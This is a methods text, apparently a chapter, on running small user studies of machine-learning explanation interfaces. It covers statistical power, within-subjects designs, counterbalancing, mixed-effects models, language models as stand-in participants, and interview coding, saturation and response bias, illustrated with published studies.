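If 30 percent of people misread the bars in the bank's feature-importance chart, a study with 12 participants has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one who does. For a fault that affects 5 percent of users, the chance is 46 percent. Twelve participants are therefore enough to reveal the most common problems, but too few to estimate how common those problems are or to rule out others.

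A small experiment can also improve a decision that someone has to make anyway. Lakens points out that without data, choosing between two interfaces is no better than tossing a coin. If one interface is truly better by 0.4 standard deviations, it will have the higher average in an experiment with 15 people per group about 86 percent of the time, but the difference will be significant less than one time in five. The 86 percent figure matters more to a design team choosing between two equally expensive layouts. Requiring a significant result makes sense when a researcher wants to claim in print that one type of explanation improves understanding, because an unreliable result can mislead many other people.

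Researchers can also combine small studies. If eight laboratories each run the loan experiment with 15 people per group, their combined estimate has an interval of about ±0.25, compared with ±0.7 for a single laboratory. Lakens suggests that a teacher could repeat a study with each year's class and combine the results after twelve years. Pooling works best when the studies use the same measure and similar conditions, and it requires researchers to share their data whatever the result. If only the laboratories with significant results published them, the combined estimate of a true effect of 0.4 would be close to 1.0, and adding more laboratories would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

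## Using each participant more than once

People differ a lot in how well they predict a model's decisions, and in a between-subjects experiment those differences obscure the effect of the interface. If Ana gets 17 loan questions right with counterfactuals and Ben gets 11 right without them, the explanations may have helped, or Ana may just be better with numbers. In a within-subjects design, every participant answers questions both with and without counterfactuals, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If Ana gets 17 right with them and 15 without, her skill with numbers has raised both scores, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

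### How pairing raises power

The analysis uses each participant's difference score. How widely these scores vary depends on r, the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If the scores have the same standard deviation (SD) in both conditions, then

SD of the differences = SD × √(2(1 − r))

Dividing the average difference by this figure gives the paired effect size, d_z, which is related to the ordinary d by

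d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

The table applies this to the loan experiment (d = 0.5, standard deviation = 4), with 30 people who each use both versions.

| Correlation between conditions | SD of the differences | d_z | Power with 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 93% |

Splitting the same 30 people into two groups of 15 would give 26 percent power. The within-subjects design does better even if each person's two scores are uncorrelated, because 30 people supply 60 scores. Brysbaert (2019) calculates in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* that detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80 percent power takes 52 people in a within-subjects design with a correlation of 0.5, and 200 people split between two groups.

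Having two versions of d causes mistakes. Brysbaert gives a made-up data set in which ten people recognise a word 17 milliseconds faster after a related word. Their reaction times correlate at 0.95 between conditions, so d_z is 0.96, although the ordinary d is 0.31. A researcher who enters an effect of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 into a power calculator will get a sample size of eight. That is correct if 0.4 is the ordinary d, but if it is d_z, the study needs 52 people. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends d_z for planning sample sizes, and a version based on the ordinary standard deviations for comparing results across studies.

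### Thirty-three people and eight interfaces

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used this design to get a fairly precise result from 33 people. The participants worked at an American national laboratory, and about half analysed data or had a background in machine learning. They played assistant botanists. In each trial they saw a leaf and a classifier's suggestion of its species, decided whether to follow the suggestion, and then learned whether it was correct.

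The explanations showed similar leaves from the classifier's training data, arranged in a grid, a tree or a network graph. A control condition had no explanation. Each of these four conditions came in two versions, one with pictures of leaves and one with rose charts, which are circular charts of the numerical features that the classifier used. All 33 participants used all eight versions, with the pictures and the rose charts in separate sessions two to five days apart. After practice, each participant completed 27 trials with each version, which gave 7,128 trials for analysis.

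Yang and colleagues measured appropriate trust, the share of trials in which a participant followed a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one. Since 20 of every 27 suggestions were correct, someone who always followed them would score 74 percent. All the explanations raised appropriate trust compared with no explanation. Yang and colleagues report a typical effect of d = 0.84, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.11, but don't specify which version of d they used. Splitting 33 people into two separate groups would give a much wider interval, from about 0.1 to 1.6. Pictures also led to far better decisions than rose charts (d = 1.90), while the three layouts differed much less.

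These results are about trust and decisions more than understanding. With pictures, a participant could identify the species herself by comparing the leaf with labelled examples, without learning anything about the classifier. Yang and colleagues write that participants could not have understood the classification process because the explanations did not reveal it. Participants also rated how well they understood each layout, but these ratings did not always match how well they made decisions. When the leaves appeared as rose charts, people rated the grid the easiest to understand but made better decisions with the tree.

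### What people carry from one interface to the next

Participants who learn how a model works through one interface carry that knowledge into the next, which researchers call a carryover effect. During a session, people also get better at the task with practice and later get tired. Yang and colleagues were worried about learning and fatigue, so they split their three-hour experiment over two days and required a one-minute break after each version.

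The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that no condition always comes first or last. With two conditions, half the participants start with each. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so researchers often use a Latin square, a set of four orders in which every condition appears once in every position. Yang and colleagues used a four-by-four square. One possible version is:

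| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | None | Grid | Graph | Tree |
| Order 2 | Grid | Tree | None | Graph |
| Order 3 | Tree | Graph | Grid | None |
| Order 4 | Graph | None | Tree | Grid |

In this square, each condition also comes directly after every other condition exactly once. Not all Latin squares have that property. If the grid always followed the control condition, for example, its results would always benefit from whatever participants had learned there.

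Counterbalancing cancels a practice effect that is the same in every order, but it can't remove carryover that is stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose people in the loan experiment get 12 answers right without explanations and 14 with counterfactuals, and practice adds one correct answer in the second round. Suppose also that people who start with counterfactuals remember everything they learned from them.

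| | Without explanations | With counterfactuals | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations first | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Counterfactuals first | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Average of both orders | 13.5 | 14.5 | +1 |

The experiment measures a benefit of one answer, although the true benefit is two and the order was perfectly balanced. The first round alone gives the correct difference, 14 against 12, because participants have nothing to carry over yet. But a researcher who uses only the first round is back to comparing two groups of 15.

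Using each participant more than once works well for testing which layout people find quicker to read, because little carries over from one condition to the next. It works less well for testing whether an explanation teaches people how the model works, because what participants learn from a successful explanation carries over and spoils the next condition.

Participants who see every version can also guess the hypothesis. Someone who uses a plain table and then a polished interactive display can usually tell which one the researchers built, and may rate it more generously to be helpful. Neutral names help a little. Yang and colleagues numbered the versions and presented them as different classifiers, although one classifier produced all the suggestions. This also encouraged people to judge each version afresh, but they could still use what they had already learned about identifying leaves.

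### Giving each interface its own material

Researchers can limit carryover by using a different model or data set in each condition. A participant might study a loan model with counterfactuals and an insurance model without them. Half the participants need the opposite pairing, or the interface paired with the easier model will look better.

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) had 16 people who develop or evaluate machine learning models each use two interfaces, ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style one. ExCritique is an interactive display for checking explanations that an AI model wrote for its answers to questions about images, along with automatic scores of their quality. Participants had ten minutes with each interface to find as many faulty explanations or doubtful scores as they could. Each interface came with a different data set, and the researchers counterbalanced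 the order of the interfaces and which data set went with which interface.

Participants reported an average of 2.44 problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a difference of 0.75 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 1.47, p = 0.04, d_z = 0.56). They did not inspect significantly more examples with ExCritique (6.25 against 5.56, p = 0.31). With 16 people, only a d_z above 0.53 can be significant, so the difference in problems reported was barely significant and the true effect may well be smaller. It would also not be significant after a Holm correction for the two outcomes. The researchers counted every problem that participants raised, without checking whether it was real. Participants rated their understanding of explanation quality higher with ExCritique (median 6.5 out of 7, against 5.5).

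Using separate data sets reduces statistical power. The published figures imply a correlation between conditions of only about 0.4 for problems found and 0.25 for examples inspected. These correlations are probably weak partly because the data sets differ and partly because the counts are small and, over ten minutes, depend mostly on chance.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dialogue with a dashboard. Both explained the same heart disease model with the same methods, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Participants answered six questions with each interface, and the order varied between people. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds, who worked online without supervision for a €25 gift card. They excluded five because their answers showed signs of improper AI assistance or other dishonest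 participation.

The largest difference was on a question about which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five remaining participants answered correctly with the dialogue. With the dashboard, all five wrongly named the feature that contributed most to the model's predictions overall. Participants also tended to rate the dialogue higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale.

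A sign test counts how many people did better with each interface. With five people, its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even a unanimous result can't be significant. Barbu and colleagues rightly avoid significance tests and call the study exploratory. The questions also differed between conditions. Every participant was asked about patient 39 in the dialogue and patient 55 on the dashboard, and patient 55 may have been a harder case. In another pair, the dialogue question was about the model and the dashboard question was about the data set. Swapping the questions between interfaces for half the participants would have separated the effect of the interface from that of the questions.

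Using each participant more than once doesn't help if none of the conditions is a suitable control. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer science students used three pages of a tool that explains the inner workings of a language model and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95 percent right, people with intermediate experience 98 percent and experts 100 percent, and the correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced barriers for beginners, but nobody answered the questions without its explanations. Scores this high also suggest a ceiling effect, and with only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

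The students rated two of the pages significantly higher than the third (p = 0.006). The researchers compared the ratings using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes that a different group of people rated each page. The Friedman test, which ranks the ratings within each person, would have suited the design better.

### Why more questions do not replace more people

Asking each participant more questions is cheaper than recruiting more participants, but it reduces only the variation due to luck on individual questions, not the variation due to real differences in ability. In the loan experiment, the standard deviation of 4 out of 20 equals 20 percentage points. If people average 65 percent correct, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Differences in ability would then have a standard deviation of about 17 points, since the two combine as squares (10² + 17² is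 roughly 20²).

| People per group | Questions per person | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 7.3 points |
| 15 | 40 | 6.8 points |
| 15 | 200 | 6.4 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 20 | 5.2 points |

Doubling the number of participants and halving the number of questions each one answers gives a more precise result than asking the original 30 participants ten times as many questions. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* found the same pattern in simulations of the McGurk effect, an illusion in which a speaker's lip movements change the syllable people hear. Increasing the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 did not raise the power to detect a difference between groups.

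Longer tests are more useful in a within-subjects design because comparing participants with themselves removes differences in general ability. People still differ in how much an explanation helps them, and only adding more people can average that out. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, show that the number of trials matters most when each person's results vary a lot from trial to trial compared with the variation between people. Extra trials can then help more than extra people. *Balance of power* reports a simulation of effects that follow a cycle, in which 15 people with two sessions each gave 54 percent power for a strong effect, while 30 people with one session each gave 36 percent.

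### Treating people and questions as samples

Each participant in the leaf experiment contributed 216 of the 7,128 trials. One person's trials are not independent, because someone who tends to trust computers will do so in trial after trial. An analysis that treated them as independent would produce confidence intervals that are much too narrow. The simplest solution is to average each person's trials within each condition before analyzing them, as Yang and colleagues did.

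Mixed-effects models can instead use every answer while keeping track of who gave it and which question it was for. For the loan experiment, such a model might treat each answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + effect of the interface + this person's ability + this question's easiness + chance

For answers that are either right or wrong, the sum predicts the odds of a correct answer. The model treats people's abilities and the easiness of the questions as samples from wider populations, and estimates how much each varies. These two terms are called random intercepts. Researchers can add random slopes, which let the effect of the interface differ between people or questions. Without them, the model assumes that explanations help everybody equally, and if they don't, it will usually overstate the precision of the estimated effect.

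Test questions are a sample too, since the researcher could have chosen a different set of 20 loan applicants. Suppose counterfactuals help only with applicants close to the approval threshold, and the test happens to include many of them. Another researcher with 20 different applicants could then find a much smaller benefit, however many people took part. A mixed-effects model with random slopes for questions widens the confidence interval to allow for this.

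Yang and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to check whether expertise, familiarity with leaves or a general tendency to trust explained the results. They fitted it to 264 averages, one for each person in each condition, with a random intercept for each person. Most of the effects were inconclusive, although non-experts seemed more confident in their decisions. The model had no term for individual leaves, because the averages combined them.

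Studies with more trials and more elaborate statistical models also still need enough people and enough items. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. The leaf experiment had 891 in each of its eight conditions. The advice may not apply to yes-or-no decisions, but most laboratory studies of explanation interfaces have far fewer than 1,600 observations per condition.

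### Testing people before the experiment

A between-subjects experiment can gain some of the same precision without any carryover between interfaces. Everyone takes a test before using an interface, and the researcher then compares the groups' final scores after adjusting for the first ones. This method, called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), removes the part of the variation in final scores that the first test predicts. If the two tests correlate at r, a share of 1 − r² of the variance is left, so N people give about the precision of

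N / (1 − r²)

people without a first test. At a correlation of 0.7, thirty people are worth 30 / 0.51, or about 59. For an effect of 0.5, power rises from 26 to about 45 percent.

That is a large gain from a few minutes of testing, but the experiment would still miss the effect more often than not. Brysbaert quotes a manuscript that used ANCOVA because its groups were not large, and calls such reasoning hopelessly overoptimistic. The gain also shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.3, thirty people with ANCOVA give only as much power as 33 without it.

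The first and final scores may not correlate highly when nobody has seen the model before, because the first test then mostly measures intuition about loans. One option is to have everyone study a different simple model without explanations and test them on that, which measures how well they learn such models. Subtracting the first score from the final one is worse than using ANCOVA. It leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance, so when the correlation r is below 0.5, the result is less precise than with no first test.

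### Language models as stand-in participants

Some researchers have tried to get around the shortage of participants by using language models in their place. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reproduced most of the conclusions of one user study of counterfactual and causal explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a broader test with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

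The average correlation was 0.65 (95 percent interval 0.54 to 0.67), and individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. In the study closest to a test of understanding, people had learned to predict blood alcohol limits. Those who learned with counterfactual explanations scored 63.6 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for causal explanations and 59.0 percent for neither. Eight of the 14 models reproduced that order on a similar task with invented data.

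This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random order of three conditions would match the human order exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. The calculation also treats the human order as certain, although some differences between conditions were only a few percentage points. In a study where healthcare workers used explanations to improve a model, two Claude models tended towards the reverse of the human order (a correlation of −0.5), but the intervals were too wide to be conclusive. The researchers also left one text classification task out of the average, because the language models did so well on it unaided that explanations had little room to help.

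Asking one language model the same question 300 times resembles giving one participant 300 trials. It shows how much that model's answers vary, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may vary differently. They recommend the method for narrowing down candidate explanations before a user study, not for replacing the study. Other researchers are more doubtful. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that the approach fails for situations too far from a model's training data, and a new type of explanation interface may be one of them.

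## Interviews after the task

Interviews after the task can show how people used an explanation, what they came to believe about the model and why they gave a high or low rating. Test scores and ratings seldom show this. Suppose a participant in the loan experiment studies the counterfactual explanations, rates her understanding 6 out of 7 and then gets only 9 of the 20 predictions right. In an interview, she might say that applicants need $14,000 in their account, which would show that she mistook one person's suggested balance for a general rule.

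The reasons participants give can change how researchers interpret a result. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) observed business process analysts using charts that explained a model's predictions. Analysts who knew machine learning understood the charts more easily but found it harder to make decisions with them, because they felt the charts mostly showed correlations, which were not enough evidence for recommending an action. Without knowing this, a researcher might have mistaken their caution for confusion.

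### Writing the questions

Most researchers use a semi-structured interview. They put the same open questions to everyone but can ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear or surprising. A guide for the loan experiment might contain these five:

1. "Here is one of the applicants you saw. Talk me through how you reached your answer."
2. "What did you do with the explanation, if anything?"
3. "Imagine that a friend is about to apply for this loan. How would you explain to them how the model decides?"
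4. "You gave your understanding a 6 out of 7. Why that number?"
5. "Was there anything on the screen that you were unsure how to read?"

The third question asks participants to explain the model in their own words. Unlike a multiple-choice question, it doesn't suggest an answer, and the researcher can still check the reply against the model. For example, a participant who says "It only looks at your balance" is wrong if the model also uses income. The words "if anything" in the second question make it easier for participants to admit that they ignored the explanation, whereas "Did the explanation help you?" encourages them to say yes out of politeness.

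It makes sense to begin the interview with a concrete case and leave open questions for later, since *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites evidence that they produce richer answers then. The whole interview should follow the test and the ratings, because Rozenblit and Keil found that trying to explain something can change how well people think they understand it.

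### Mistakes that came from the interface

An earlier study shows how much interviews can add to a null result. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) asked 30 people to judge whether medical articles belonged to the topics a classifier had assigned to them. Each participant judged 12 articles with a plain interface and 12 with one that showed the classifier's confidence as a percentage and highlighted the sentences that had influenced the classifier most. The classifier had classified half the articles in each set correctly.

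Participants judged 63 percent of the articles correctly with these features and 60 percent without them, which was not a significant difference. On seven-point scales, however, their average confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2 and their self-reported understanding of the predictions rose from 3.3 to 5.3.

In the exit interview, the moderator first asked about participants' general strategies. Participants then looked again at up to four of their own decisions from each condition, two right and two wrong, and explained their reasoning without knowing which were which. Some of the mistakes came from the interface itself:

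- The classifier assigned a topic whenever its confidence was above 50 percent, so a value just above 50 meant that it was very unsure. Some participants took 50 percent to mean "somewhat confident".
- Two participants rejected correct predictions simply because the confidence value was close to 60 percent.
- Twelve participants thought that a brighter highlight meant more keywords about the topic, although a single influential word could be enough.
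- Some agreed with wrong predictions because they saw a high percentage and relevant words in the highlighted sentences. They didn't check whether those words concerned the main subject of the article.

The accuracy scores could not have revealed these misreadings. The features may also have prevented some errors and caused others, and the scores would not separate these effects. The interviews don't show how many errors each misreading caused. To measure that, researchers could run another experiment in which some people see "very unsure" instead of "52 percent".

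### From recordings to themes

Researchers usually start the analysis by transcribing the recordings. A screen recording also helps, because "I went by this one" means little unless the researcher can see what the participant was pointing at. The researchers then attach a short label, called a code, to each relevant passage in the transcripts and group related codes into themes, as in these invented examples from the loan experiment.

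| What the participant said | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| "One bar was much longer, so I stopped there." | Reads only the top feature | Explanation as a shortcut |
| "I just went with whatever it told him to change." | Copies the suggested change | Explanation as a shortcut |
| "You need fourteen thousand, then they say yes." | Applies one person's target to everyone | Stretching a single case |
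| "More savings can't hurt, obviously." | Assumes that more is always better | Stretching a single case |

Researchers can write the codes in advance or develop them while reading, and Qu and colleagues combined the two approaches. All three researchers analysed the answers of three participants and agreed on four broad categories, such as challenges with the features and reasons for wrong decisions. One of them then coded all 30 interviews, adding codes within those categories as new points came up. The team published its codebook, the list of codes with definitions, so readers can see what counted as a challenge.

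### Whether two coders should agree

If a second person codes the same passages independently, researchers can check whether others would apply the codes in the same way. The percentage of matching decisions is a poor measure of this, because two coders who seldom use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching decisions, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code.

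Suppose two coders check 100 passages for the code "reads only the top feature". Both apply it to 15 passages, only the first applies it to 6, only the second to 4, and neither to the other 75. They agree on 90 percent of the passages. The first coder used the code on 21 passages and the second on 19, so chance agreement is 0.21 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.81, or about 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

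A widely cited scale labels agreement values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that its creators admitted the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". McDonald and her colleagues examined papers published from 2016 to 2018 at CHI and a related conference, and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported an agreement statistic.

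Some researchers omit the agreement statistic on principle. *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* divides thematic analysis, the search for themes in qualitative data, into three schools: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive. The coding reliability school treats agreement between coders as a mark of quality. In the reflexive school, the researcher's interpretation is part of the method, so two researchers can reasonably develop different themes from the same interview. According to the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, psychologists closely associated with the reflexive approach, don't advocate multiple coders or agreement statistics for it.

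McDonald and colleagues also consider the statistic unnecessary when codes are only a step towards a theory, or when coding requires hardly any interpretation. But they see a strong case for it when the findings depend on counts. Interview findings in controlled experiments often depend on counts. If eight people misread the explanation in one condition and two in the other, the result depends on what the coder counted as a misreading.

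The 2019 guidelines are now a standard reference. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analysed how 919 publications cite them and found a recurring tension between interpretive aims and expectations about coding and agreement. They would rather researchers traced how they reached an interpretation than relied on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices".

### How many interviews are enough

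Interviewers often justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or no new information. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) reviews the evidence on how soon this happens. In one set of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, 70 percent of the 114 themes had come up after six interviews and 92 percent after twelve.

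If researchers measure saturation as a share of all the themes found, it always reaches 100 percent at the last interview, whether or not they should have continued. Guest and colleagues therefore compare new themes with those from the first few interviews only. Suppose the first four interviews in the loan experiment produce 20 themes, and the next four add two, one, one and none. The researcher looks at two interviews at a time. The fifth and sixth add three themes, or 15 percent of the original 20, the sixth and seventh add 10 percent, and the seventh and eighth add 5 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the researcher can report saturation after eight interviews. A stricter researcher can look at three interviews at a time or require that they add no new themes.

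One objection to using saturation to set sample size is that rare themes need far more interviews than common ones. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that if 10 percent of people hold a theme, a study needs 29 participants for an 80 percent chance of hearing it at least twice. That calculation assumes a random sample and a known prevalence, and interviewers rarely have either. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* recommends aiming for near saturation but warns that looser interview guides and participants who know less about the subject may require more interviews.

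Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, make the more basic objection that saturation assumes themes already exist in the data and a researcher can eventually find them all. In reflexive analysis, researchers generate meaning by interpreting the data, so another reading can always produce something new. Researchers therefore have to judge when to stop, and they cannot fully make that judgment in advance.

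Researchers comparing interfaces also have to consider each condition separately, because participants in the control group weren't shown counterfactuals and so can't misread them. Saturation concerns the range of themes, not how often each one occurs, so it can't show which of two charts people misread more often.

### Twenty people and three explanations

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) used an experiment, questionnaires and interviews to study DashAI, an open-source program for training machine learning models without programming. Its explanation interface offers three methods. Permutation feature importance measures how much worse the model performs when one feature's values are shuffled. A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted probability changes with one feature. KernelSHAP explains a single prediction by estimating SHAP values.

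The researchers randomly assigned ten novices and ten machine learning experts to two conditions, with five novices and five experts in each. In the progressive condition, participants generated and interpreted the three explanations one at a time. In the combined condition, they generated all three and interpreted them together.

Sessions lasted about an hour. Participants trained models, watched a video on how to read the explanations, and then used them on a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Afterwards they filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, responded to ten statements about trust, and completed a questionnaire on the usability of the whole program. The session ended with open-ended interview questions.

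Participants mostly liked the explanations, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on all eight satisfaction items. These ratings don't show that anyone understood the model, because the study had no test questions with correct answers. Success rates on the explanation tasks were between 80 and 100 percent, but the published criterion only required participants to display an explanation and interpret it aloud, not to interpret it correctly.

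Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations made the system seem more predictable and participants feel more confident. The study can't support this, because everyone had explanations and nobody rated the system before seeing them. Responses to the trust statements were also only loosely related to one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.60). The researchers don't report a usability score.

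Random assignment guards against confounding only in the comparison of the two conditions. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between them (U = 38, p = 0.38). Ten people in each condition make 100 pairs with one person from each, so a U of 38 means that the person from one condition was more satisfied in 62 percent of the pairs, counting ties as half. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is 37 to 87 percent. With groups this small, only a difference of more than about 0.9 standard deviations could have been significant, so either way of presenting the explanations may still be considerably better.

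Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts (p = 0.082), but researchers can't randomly assign expertise, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. The analysis also reduced each person's average rating to "high" or "low". The published p-value is consistent with high ratings from seven of the ten novices and three of the ten experts. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, would give about 0.18 for that split.

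The interviews could have explained the difference. Abarca and colleagues suggest that experts need more depth to diagnose errors, but experts might also distrust these methods or, like the analysts in the study by Rizzi and colleagues, want evidence of causes. Ten experts are enough to learn which of these reasons come up. However, the paper presents no codes, themes or quotations from the interviews, so readers can't tell whether the experts said they needed more depth.

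### The same questions after each interface

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, made fuller use of their interviews. Sixteen people, mostly from scientific and technical fields, explored unfamiliar scientific topics with two chat interfaces, both using the language model GPT-5 mini. One was conventional, and the other had a slider that switched each answer between five levels of complexity. Neither interface explained a model's decisions, but the interview design would also suit studies of interfaces that do.

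Participants thought aloud while using each interface for 15 minutes and answered questions immediately afterwards, while they still remembered it well. The interviewer asked the same core questions in both conditions, such as how participants used the system, what worked well, and whether they ever had too much or too little information. After the slider condition, the interviewer added questions such as when the slider was or wasn't helpful and whether participants could tell its levels apart. Only the answers to the core questions can be compared between conditions, because the conventional interface has no slider.

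Thirteen of the 16 participants said they appreciated the slider's flexibility. Stronger evidence comes from the conventional chat, where seven people typed the level of complexity they wanted. Four of them had not yet seen the slider, so they can't have done it to please its designers.

In the interviews, ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August then measured the texts, and the results supported the complaint. In a test with 459 scientific questions, GPT-5 mini used more jargon at level 2 than at level 1 in 86 percent of cases, but each later step up increased the jargon only about half the time.

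One author drafted the codebook from four sessions, revised it with the other author, and then coded the remaining sessions. They did not calculate an agreement statistic because both had been consulted on the coding, and they cite the guidelines by McDonald and colleagues in support. But those guidelines favour calculating one when findings depend on counts, as the "13 of 16" finding does.

### Politeness and hindsight

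Participants often want to please the researcher. In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strongly this affects interviews. In Bangalore, they showed 200 men the same video clip on two identical phones, and the interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Of the men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The bias was strongest when a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator, with 35 preferring her phone and 7 the other.

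Many participants gave detailed reasons for a difference that didn't exist. One student praised the "better frame rate" of the interviewer's video player. Dell and colleagues think that participants believed what they said, which would be a worse problem than politeness. People asked to justify a choice can come up with a plausible reason afterwards, so a fluent account of how an explanation helped is weak evidence that it did.

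In interviews by Qu and colleagues, eleven participants said that the highlighting helped them finish more quickly, but the recorded times were longer with the explanation features, at 120 seconds per article compared with 105. Those eleven may have been exceptions, or the confidence values may have added more time than the highlighting saved. Comparing each person's statement with their own log would settle which.

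Quotations can also mislead, because the researchers choose which remarks readers see. If 14 people found the counterfactuals confusing and one called them "a revelation", a paper could quote only that person, and the quotation would be accurate. Researchers can guard against this by looking for remarks that contradict each theme and quoting some of them.

Counts can mislead in a different way from quotations, even though they seem more objective. If six of 15 people mention that the bars were confusing, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 68 percent, and even that assumes that the 15 are a random sample and all considered the matter. In an open interview, the other nine may have been just as confused but talked about something else. Guest and colleagues note that a person who doesn't express a theme hasn't necessarily rejected it. Asking everyone the same direct question,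 preferably in a larger sample, would better show how many were confused.

### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is an interviewer who did not build the system and says so. A second experiment by Dell and colleagues supports this. They made one of the two videos visibly worse. When the foreign interviewer presented the worse video as her own, 27 of 50 rickshaw drivers preferred it, compared with 4 of 50 when the script linked neither video to her.

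Even with an independent interviewer, participants' answers can be biased if they can tell which interface the researchers favour. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair differed only in cosmetic details and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the one labelled "new". Neutral names, such as the numbers in the leaf experiment, avoid that cue.

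Participants are also less likely to give polite answers when asked about specific events than when asked for opinions. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to collect facts where possible and check them against other data. An interviewer can open the log and ask, "You changed your answer on this applicant. What had you just looked at?" The participant may still misremember, but the interviewer can use the log to catch some errors.

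Researchers' expectations can affect how they code the interviews, so the coder should not know which condition a passage came from. Someone else can remove the names of the interfaces and mix the passages from all conditions before coding begins. This works for answers to general questions, such as how the participant thinks the model decides, but not for descriptions of the interface itself, because a participant who mentions moving a slider reveals the condition.

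## Experiments with hundreds of participants

Interviews can reveal which misreadings an interface causes. To measure how common they are, or to detect a modest difference between two interfaces, researchers need far more people than most laboratories can bring in, so they usually recruit participants online.

### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) is an early large example, with four preregistered experiments and 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some saw a model that used two features (bathrooms and square footage) and others one that used eight. Within each group, some could also see how much each feature added to the price, such as $350,000 per bathroom,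 while for others the model was a black box. A fifth group had no model. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same in all four model conditions, so only the presentation differed.

After ten practice apartments, participants saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between the guess and the prediction measured objective understanding. The 12th apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it gave too much weight to bathrooms. Participants who noticed the problem should have given estimates further from its prediction.

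People who could see inside the two-feature model predicted its output much better than the other groups. The published test statistic implies an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although participants would have done better on average by copying it. On the invented apartment, people who could see inside either model deviated less from the model's mistaken price than people with a black box (p = 0.003), a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

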